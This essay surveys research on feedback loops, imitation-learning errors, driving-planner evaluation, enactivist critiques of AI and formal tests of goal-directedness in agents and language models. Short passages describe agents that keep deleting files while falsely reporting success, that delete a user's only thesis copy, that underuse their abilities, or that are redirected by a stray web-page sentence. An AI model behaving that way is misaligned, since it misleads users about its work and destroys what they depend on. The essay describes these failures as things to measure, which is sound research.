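Text generation has its own version of the compounding argument. If each step is correct with probability p, an answer of t steps is correct with probability pᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning to argue that models which generate text one piece at a time are doomed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. If p is the model's accuracy at each step, the number is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is 69 steps if p is 99 per cent and 693 if p is 99.9 per cent, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. Both calculations assume that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

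Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, answering without written reasoning, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to a wrong total.

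To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories, but errors in those histories still affected them. This is positive feedback, in which a mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement may have trained them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also note that these models start each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing the old turns from an ordinary model's input helped too, which at least partly supports the second explanation.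 GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The arithmetic of compounding errors is therefore not enough to show that word-by-word generation must fail.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) narrows down where such loops fail. Its models wrote down a counter at each step, read it back and added one. The counter worked where the running totals had failed, presumably because adding one is easy. But inserting blocks of text into the input damaged the counter, which the model had to carry from step to step, far more than it damaged the model's handling of the current item.

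### Mistaking an action for evidence

A system can also go wrong without making any mistake in predicting the expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but these don't include what the expert was told.

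The model correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, in line with its predictions, and then treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

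The remedy comes from structural causal models. The expert's choice depends on where the prize is, so it carries information about the prize. When the model chooses, it replaces that dependence with its own random pick, which is an intervention. In symbols, with *a* for the action,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

A model should therefore learn from the effects of its actions and never from the fact that it took them.

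The delusion can persist after the first choice. Suppose the expert is right 90 per cent of the time. The model picks box 1, and then a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time points to box 2. If the model counts its own pick as expert evidence, it still gives box 1 a 79 per cent chance, when the correct figure is 30 per cent.

Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to how the brain seems to send a copy of each motor command to the senses, so that people don't mistake sensations they cause themselves for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. The problem also disappears if the model has access to everything the expert used to decide.

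*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested another remedy. Experts set 15 levers to a target pattern, and only they knew the last five settings. A model trained on their records could work out the first ten, but the records contained no examples of searching for the last five, because the experts already knew them. Training the model further on its own attempts reduced the delusion.

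*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a more familiar case, in which a driver brakes for a hazard and braking turns on a light on the dashboard. In recordings, the light is a good predictor of braking a moment later. An imitator that has learned to brake when the light is on will keep braking once it has started, but the light won't prompt it to start.

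Extra information can make imitation worse. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the expert acts on an orientation that the imitator can't see. A compass reading depends on both the orientation and the wind, and the wind also affects the reward. An imitator that follows the compass makes choices that vary with the wind, although the expert's choices don't.

It is less clear how often today's large models delude themselves in exactly this way. *BrokenMath* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to invent a theorem, secretly replaced it with a false one, and asked for a proof. Models could accept the false theorem as their own and "prove" it. This failure is related, but a model might accept a false theorem whoever it came from, and the experiment doesn't involve hidden knowledge like that of the recorded experts in Ortega's problem.

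*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found nearly the opposite fault in agents that act in simulated environments, which held on to wrong beliefs after observations that should have changed them. Adding a correct description of the environment to the agents' input improved their beliefs and success rates. The fault appeared in agents trained on demonstrations and in those trained by reinforcement learning, so practice at acting and observing the results doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the feedback it gets.

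### Recorded scores and actual driving

Researchers often test a driving system by comparing its planned path with the path a human driver took in a recorded drive. This is an open-loop test, because the recording stays the same whatever the system plans. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated car and has to respond to the results of its own actions.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores are out of 100.

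| Planner | Match with recorded path | Simulated driving, other cars replay the recording | Simulated driving, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planner that best predicted human driving was a poor driver. Its small errors accumulated until, in one example, it left the road. The Intelligent Driver Model, over twenty years old, did much better by following a rule for acceleration:

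dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the car in front, *a* is the maximum acceleration and δ determines how sharply the car's acceleration falls as it nears its target speed. The target speed v₀ and the safety margin s* work much like reference values, and the rule keeps correcting the car's speed as conditions change.

In the bottom row, replaying a human's exact path matches the recording perfectly, but the score falls to 80 when other cars react. The human was responding to what those cars did at the time, and a fixed path can't adjust when they do something else.

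The contrast has other causes. The open-loop score falls with any departure from the human's path, so a planner that safely chooses another lane scores badly. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, warns that the closed-loop test may favour the Intelligent Driver Model because the reacting cars follow a similar rule. That similarity can't explain the whole result, because the model did almost as well among cars that replayed the recording.

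PDM-Hybrid does not clearly show that one planner can be good at both tasks, because it raised its open-loop score by improving a part of the plan that the car never carries out. The simulator steers by only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan, and PDM-Hybrid's learned part adjusts only what comes after.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that developers still commonly train and test learned planners on driving logs, and that planners that score well on them can collide, stall or brake abruptly once they control the car. It also cites evidence that the car's own current motion explains much of the score in these open-loop tests, so a planner can do well while making little use of information about the traffic.

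### The enactive criticism of passive learning

Enactivists and their allies have objections to AI beyond poor performance. In 2024 Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, including Karl Friston, argued that generative AI learns passive models, whereas living things have to predict and control the sensory effects of their own actions. They held that an organism's actions keep testing its model of the world, and that genuine understanding depends on this testing. That year, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros also argued that large language models are not autonomous agents, because their own activity neither produces them nor sets their norms.

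In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026), the latter a founder of reinforcement learning, make a similar criticism of mainstream AI. They think it neglects continual experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. They borrow an example from other critics of language models, in which a system has learned the order of traffic lights from video. It can predict that red follows yellow, but if the light breaks, it doesn't know how to stop the traffic or find the fault.

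Reinforcement learning does better by their standards. A thermostat can register how far the current temperature is from its target, while a reinforcement learner can also evaluate a whole course of action by its results. But a designer still chooses the reward, so the standard of success comes from outside the system.

The traffic-light argument works well against a system that has seen only lights changing, but less well against one trained on text, because people write about broken lights, crossing buttons and repairs. These accounts describe interventions and their results. A learner can therefore find out what an action does without taking it, unless it is misled by something the original actor knew and the record leaves out, as in the prize-and-frog example.

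*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can learn much about a feedback loop without acting in it. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the exchanges between two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. They could then read a separate set of probabilities for each agent's hidden state from the network's internal activity, with a nearly perfect fit. When they replaced one agent's set with the set from a different history, the network's prediction moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct new prediction.

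Describing the two agents separately also takes fewer numbers. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has two possible actions, a joint description needs 17 numbers, while separate descriptions need 7. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint record of two signals could have come from two agents in a loop. Finding such a division in a network is therefore evidence of an efficient way to predict, but it doesn't prove that two agents produced the record. The agents they studied were tiny, and not every process they tried could be steered in this way.

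Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they have not yet made their ideas testable. One open question is whether embodiment requires a robot or whether a software agent with tools would count. If such an agent counts, part of the criticism would not apply to many current systems.

### What models now do in mathematics and control

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. No one can see or handle an infinite-dimensional space, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that a system needs its own body for advanced reasoning. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't need feedback loops, because developers usually follow training on recorded text with reinforcement learning, and a model working on a proof can check and revise its steps or send them to a proof-checking program. An enactivist can also correctly point out that people with bodies wrote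 the mathematics the models learned from, but in doing so concedes that a system can gain the benefits of a body through records.

Robot experiments test the criticism more directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

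The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to the goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

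This is a serious problem for the view that models built from recorded text can't guide a body through an unfamiliar room. It is also what one would expect if handling soft or awkward objects depends on fine, fast feedback. Anthropic's tests fit this picture. Models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could do real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. In control terms, the language model sets the reference values and a faster loop holds the robot to them.

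In *HomeBody*, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same division of labour on a real humanoid robot. A general model chose among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and could change its next decision when a skill failed. The robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen with no training for that room.

Delay remains a problem. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra guided a two-armed robot using camera images. It succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. But the set-up needed adjustments for the model's slow responses, and each attempt cost about $5.

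### Separating recordings, practice and feedback

Success in a loop doesn't show which factor produced it. The humanoid models had learned from recordings and presumably from reinforcement training, had practised before the test, and could see the results of their movements during it. Astra's 61 successes reflect all of these together.

Robots can learn more from recordings alone than many roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, one roboticist says he had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots learned both tasks from video of people operating them remotely, hundreds of times per task. Although the robots did not practice on their own, they still relied on feedback, because each demonstration records a person correcting errors in a closed loop and the trained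 robot visually monitors its own actions.

The clearest test of practice copies the design of the experiment with kittens on a carousel. In 2021 Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney trained one network to play Atari games and trained a second, of the same design, on the first one's experience. The second network usually played much worse, although both had learned from the same games. It could not try the actions it had wrongly rated as good, so it had no way to find those errors. This is strong evidence that acting can matter beyond the data it produces, at least for networks that learn the value of actions by reinforcement. It doesn't show this for networks that imitate an expert or predict text.

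*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies the idea to language agents. An agent trained only on expert demonstrations never sees the results of choices the experts rejected, so the paper proposes letting it make some of those choices and learn from the outcomes, even without a reward. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will learn first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement in simulation, the same order in which developers now train language models.

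Feedback at run time is easier to isolate, because researchers can remove it without retraining the model. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes such tests on simulated robots steered by language models. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

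The robot still had its cameras, so this test weakened the loop without opening it. That may be why the system could still usually finish the task, though with about twice the effort. In another test, the researchers removed the record of what the robot had already done. The full system had put a block into a box in all four layouts, but without the record it succeeded in only two. In both failures, the robot picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to put it down. Four layouts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the failures suggest that current camera images are not always enough and that the system also needed to know what it had just tried in order to change its approach.

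## Tests of goal-directedness for artificial agents

The robot that kept making the same failed attempt to put down a block was persistent, but it is hard to tell from its movements alone whether it was pursuing a goal or just repeating itself. Since 2018, several groups, most of them with members at DeepMind, have proposed formal tests for such cases. The tests give different results even for a thermostat, mainly because they measure different things.

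### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

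Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.70. If the mouse went the intended way only 25 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to 0.30, and a mouse that had learned this would head left.

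The test needs a list of variables, here the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. It also needs experiments that change each variable's *mechanism*, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the chance that the mouse slips.

1. Change one mechanism, hold all but one of the others fixed, and record whether the remaining one responds.
2. Repeat the change after cutting off all effects of the variable that responded. If its mechanism still responds, it was not adapting for the sake of its consequences.
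3. Repeat the change after cutting off all effects of the variable whose mechanism changed. If the response survives, that variable matters to the agent for its own sake.

The mouse's policy responds to the ice only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is just a means. The resulting graph marks the mouse's move as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

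Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and could have learned about it. A mouse that never learned about the new ice would look like the rock. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. It also allows causal loops between mechanisms but not between ordinary variables, so a researcher must first represent heating and temperature as separate variables at each time step.

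A network trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally fails the test because its policy can no longer change, although the network and its training process together pass. Language models are harder to classify because their weights stay fixed during use but their behaviour can change after they read the result of a command.

### Scoring a candidate goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give goal-directedness a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They calculate the score from a policy, an environment in which they can also try out other policies, and a candidate goal, written as a utility U for each outcome.

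From the candidate goal they build a family of predictions, one for each level of competence. Each is as random as it can be while still doing that well, which is why they call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action d is

π_β(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

U(d) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With n actions available, the score is

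MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does. A score of zero means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let cheese be worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 80 per cent. This prediction's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while chance gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

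A mouse that went *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving the score a minus sign in such cases would fix this, but they use the simpler version.

The measure was also tested on simulated agents that crossed a small grid beside a cliff. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. With three, it scored only 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at the goal. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when a neural network searched for the best-fitting goal instead, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were the only goals.

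### Agents and devices

An older test, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), compares how well two kinds of description predict a system's recorded behaviour. One describes the system as a device, using a table that gives its reaction to each situation, and the other describes it as an agent that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The test starts with even odds between the two and uses Bayes' rule to update them from the record.

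A marker moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
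| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The result depends on what the researcher allows each description to contain. When the marker set off towards one balloon and then went to another, the device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, where lower is better. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description improved to 30.3 and fitted much better than the device description. Kenton and colleagues add that the test is based only on what a system does, so it can classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to move like one.

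### Three controllers and a reversed heater

Suppose a room starts each hour at 17°C or 23°C, equally often and in random order. Turning the heater on for the hour raises the temperature by 3°C and leaving it off lowers it by 3°C, so one of the two settings always brings the room to 20°C. A timer keeps the heater on all the time. A thermostat turns it on whenever the room starts below 20°C. A learning controller tracks how each setting changes the temperature and picks the one that should bring the room to 20°C.

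After 20 hours, someone reverses the heater, so that "on" cools the room by 3 degrees and "off" warms it by 3. The learning controller makes two mistakes before it adjusts. The trial runs for another 20 hours.

| Test | Timer | Thermostat | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable: variance of the final temperature, relative to a switch nobody touches | 100%, then 100% | 0%, then 400% | 0%, then 0% after relearning |
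| MEG for ending the hour at 20°C | 0, then 0 | 0.69, then 0.69 | 0.69, then 0.69 after relearning |
| Agent or device, over all 40 hours | Device | Device | Agent |
| Discovering agents, system alone | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Discovering agents, system and its designers | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The timer fails all the tests that examine a system on its own, but their results for the thermostat differ. Before the reversal, the thermostat controls the room perfectly and gets the highest possible MEG. Orseau and colleagues' formulas also give it an 85 per cent chance of being an agent if a device may react only to whether the room is cold or warm. The researchers regard thermostats as a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple.

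After the reversal, the thermostat cools a cold room and warms a warm one, so the room always ends the hour at 14°C or 26°C. The loop now has positive feedback, which the test for the controlled variable detects at once. MEG does not detect it, because consistently wrong actions are as predictable as consistently right ones. Over the full 40 hours, the odds in Orseau and colleagues' test reach about 13 billion to one in favour of a device, because one table of reactions fits the thermostat's behaviour in both halves, but no single goal does. For the learning controller, the odds are about 390 million to one in favour of an agent.

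MEG would better distinguish the thermostat from the learning controller if a researcher calculated one score across both kinds of wiring. The thermostat, right half the time, would score 0, and the learning controller, right 38 times out of 40, would score 0.49. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using interventions in this way, but leave it to future work.

Kenton and colleagues discuss the reversed heater and conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that a thermostat with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the reversal. By the same reasoning, the timer and its designers are also an agent. The designers are agents, but including them in the system removes the difference between a device that senses the room and one that doesn't.

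The thermostat's failure after the reversal does not show that it never had a reference value. The test for the controlled variable shows whether a system holds something steady, while reversing the heater shows whether it can find new means when the old ones stop working. Similarly, a cyclist whose handlebars someone had secretly reversed would probably fall off despite trying to stay upright.

Whether even the learning controller adapted depends on what a researcher calls its policy. Its rule for switching the heater changed, but its rule for learning from mistakes stayed the same, so a researcher who called the whole learning procedure the policy would find that nothing had adapted.

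### How hard language models try

Large language models can do many things that they don't bother to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal in its instructions:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

One test of goal-directedness compares a model's result on a task with the result it would get if it used its full ability. Researchers estimate the second result by testing the model on each part of the task separately and simulating how well a model with those skills would do overall. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are drawn evenly from between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the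 two tallest make one of 17. The score is the model's improvement over random choice divided by the improvement its skills should allow. If a model's measuring skills should let it build towers of 16.8 centimetres on average, but it builds towers of 16.2, it scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Each model had four tasks:

- build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements of the blocks;
- work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height;
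- actually build two such towers, although a fifth of its actions turned into random ones and a fifth of the replies contained distracting text;
- do the same without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their small shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring could have been due to chance.

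The models failed most clearly at measuring. A single reading of a 10-centimetre block was typically wrong by about a centimetre, and averaging four readings would halve that error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. In a run of the simpler tower task, the same model measured the two tallest of four blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

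Long inputs did not explain most of the drop, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something stable.

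However, if a model also underuses its ability on the separate subtasks, the measure will underestimate that ability and give the model too high a score. Developers may also have trained models to be brief, which competes with measuring carefully. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Two studies from 2026 examine models' internal workings as well as their behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, navigate to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs with no door, and 75 per cent of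 its wasted moves in that setting took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having.

The researchers also trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Some of these matches would be expected by chance, because a random move would also sometimes suit the reconstructed grid. Altering the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The study therefore provides good evidence that the model's activity contains information about the grid, but only weak evidence that this information guides its moves.

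Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, 2026) found stronger causal evidence in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They identified 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, whose output indicates which step of a program the model will write next. A description read from these heads matched the upcoming step more than 90 per cent of the time, even several tokens before the code for it began. When the researchers copied this output into a half-written program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step in different code.

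A model of this kind can't carry an internal state forward indefinitely as it writes. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with the text so far and writes what is missing. This closely resembles a control loop, with the instructions as the reference value and the growing text as the controlled variable. The resemblance is limited, because models of this size did not reliably keep to their goal when the researchers put obstacles in the text.

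### A folder with a size limit

The test for the controlled variable is designed around obstacles and is easy to adapt to software. Suppose a user asks an agent to keep a folder below 1,000 megabytes, and the folder starts at 900. In one trial, another program adds 20 megabytes an hour for ten hours, and in a second trial it adds 200 an hour for the same time. Without control, the folder would reach 1,100 megabytes in the first trial and 2,900 in the second.

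A script that deletes 50 megabytes every hour, whatever the folder's size, would leave 600 megabytes in the first trial and 2,400 in the second. It would seem to work well in the first trial. An agent that controls the folder's size should end both trials at or below the 1,000-megabyte limit, and should not need to delete anything until the folder gets close to that limit.

| Change | Expected if the agent controls the size | Result that counts against control |
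|---|---|---|
| Add files at different rates | Deletions rise to match, and the folder stays below the limit | Deletions are unrelated to the folder's size |
| Make "delete" move files to a hidden subfolder that still counts towards the size | The agent sees that the size hasn't fallen and tries something else | The agent goes on deleting and reports success while the folder grows |
| Hide the size and every other clue to it | Control fails, or the agent stops and asks for help | The folder stays below the limit through unpredictable additions |
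| Make the reading 300 megabytes too low | The real size can rise to 1,300 | The real size stays below 1,000 |

In the third row, a folder that stays small doesn't count as a success. If the agent can't sense the size, something else must be limiting it, perhaps a disk quota. The last row tests only whether the agent controls the reading. An agent that passes the first test but ignores the false reading may be adding up the file sizes itself.

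Failing the second test is weaker evidence against control, because the agent, like the thermostat, might be able to control the size only while its usual action works. It might also not know how to empty the subfolder. With Everitt and colleagues' method, a tester can check this by asking the agent directly to empty the subfolder. A failure in the main test then counts against the agent's goal-directedness only if it can empty the subfolder when asked.

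An agent that seems to limit disk usage by deleting files could instead be controlling the number of files. To find out, an experimenter could add one 400-megabyte file in one trial and 400 one-megabyte files in another. If the agent deletes files only in the second trial, it is controlling the number of files rather than the space they take up.

An agent can pass all of these tests and still serve its user badly, for instance by deleting the only copy of the user's thesis. Researchers have begun to measure this fault separately. *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses a language model to score agents that operate a computer on "blind goal-directedness" and on whether they carried out the undesired action.

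### Whether the goal is the system's own

The most general objection is that a clever enough observer can fit a goal to any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues accept that every deterministic policy gets the top score if the candidate goal can refer to the policy's own actions, because the goal can then be to take exactly those actions. They conclude that scoring a language model by the text it produces would be uninformative. To avoid this problem, they define goals only by effects on the world. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead check whether a policy is nearly optimal for many simple goals that reward only a few states.

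Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such remedy will produce an objective measure. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random wandering looks the same as heading for the hole. They also ask whether a cheese-seeking mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger.

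An experimenter can test the black hole case by holding the mouse's legs still. If the mouse still ends up in the hole, its movements weren't responsible. The question about cheese is another instance of Scheffler's problem of too many goals, and experimenters can narrow down the possible goals by offering different cheeses or feeding the mouse first. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this never reduces the list to one. But a measure can depend on which goals a researcher compares and still be objective about that comparison, as with the folder's size and the number of files.

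The choice of variables is a more practical worry. If a researcher leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that two mice competing for the same cheese must each guess what the other will do, and that the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious limit for the many agents that now work with people or with one another.

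Goals that come from a prompt may also be shallow. Everitt and colleagues tested only such goals, and the useless key suggests that habits from training can compete with them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for self-directed agency that lasts across different settings. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect scores 1. These ratings need careful interpretation, because a good assistant should drop a task when its user says so. Dropping the task because of a stray sentence on a web page is clearer evidence of a shallow goal.

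No behavioural test can establish that a goal is the system's own in the enactivist sense. Two agents that behave identically under every disturbance get identical scores, even if only one has to maintain itself. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that there are also bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new surroundings from its past behaviour, even if the agent is guided by a world model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) avoids the question of ownership by using words such as "belief" and "preference" only to describe measured behaviour and internal activity.

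### Predictions that would separate the accounts

The integral thermostat and the simplest active-inference thermostat obey the same equation, so watching one of them hold a room at 20°C can't show which it is, but making its sensor noisier might. In active inference, the gain, which sets how strongly the agent corrects errors, is inversely proportional to the combined variance of the sensory signal and the expectation. If a noisier sensor doubles that total, an agent that has learned how noisy the sensor is should correct errors half as strongly, while a controller with a fixed gain should correct them as strongly as before. However, engineers also build ordinary controllers that respond more gently to noisy sensors, so weaker correction would rule out only fixed-gain feedback.

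A better test would look inside the agent. With a sensor reading of 17°C and a goal of 20°C, the simple active-inference agent estimated the room temperature as 18.5°C. If only the goal is changed, to 25°C, the estimate should rise to 21°C. A controller that keeps its reference value separate from its perception should still estimate 17°C. Researchers could look for this shift with methods like those Arghal and colleagues used to reconstruct the grid. Active-inference models that store preferences separately from beliefs don't predict the shift, so finding none would not count against them.

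Dynamical accounts predict that if an agent has two stable ways of doing a task, like Kelso's two patterns of finger movement, gradually speeding it up should make it switch at a particular speed, and slowing it down may not make it switch back. Just before the switch, it should take longer and longer to recover from small pushes. This slower recovery is the more useful sign, because an on–off thermostat also switches at different temperatures on the way up and on the way down, but its recovery does not slow first. A negative result would count against the model being tested, but hardly against dynamical cognitive science as a whole, which can describe almost any pattern.

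To test the self-maintenance account, an engineer could build a robot that has to rebuild its own parts, which decay in the cold, and give it the job of keeping a building at 20°C. The engineer would then replace the parts with ones that decay in the warmth. If the robot's goals depend on its upkeep, it should begin to let the building cool before the damage becomes irreversible, without new instructions. An ordinary controller would hold 20°C until it broke down. But the engineer could also make a durable robot let the building cool, by adding a second feedback loop that reads a damage gauge and resets the thermostat. Enactivists would say that only the first robot has a purpose of its own, but the robots' behaviour would not settle whether they are right.
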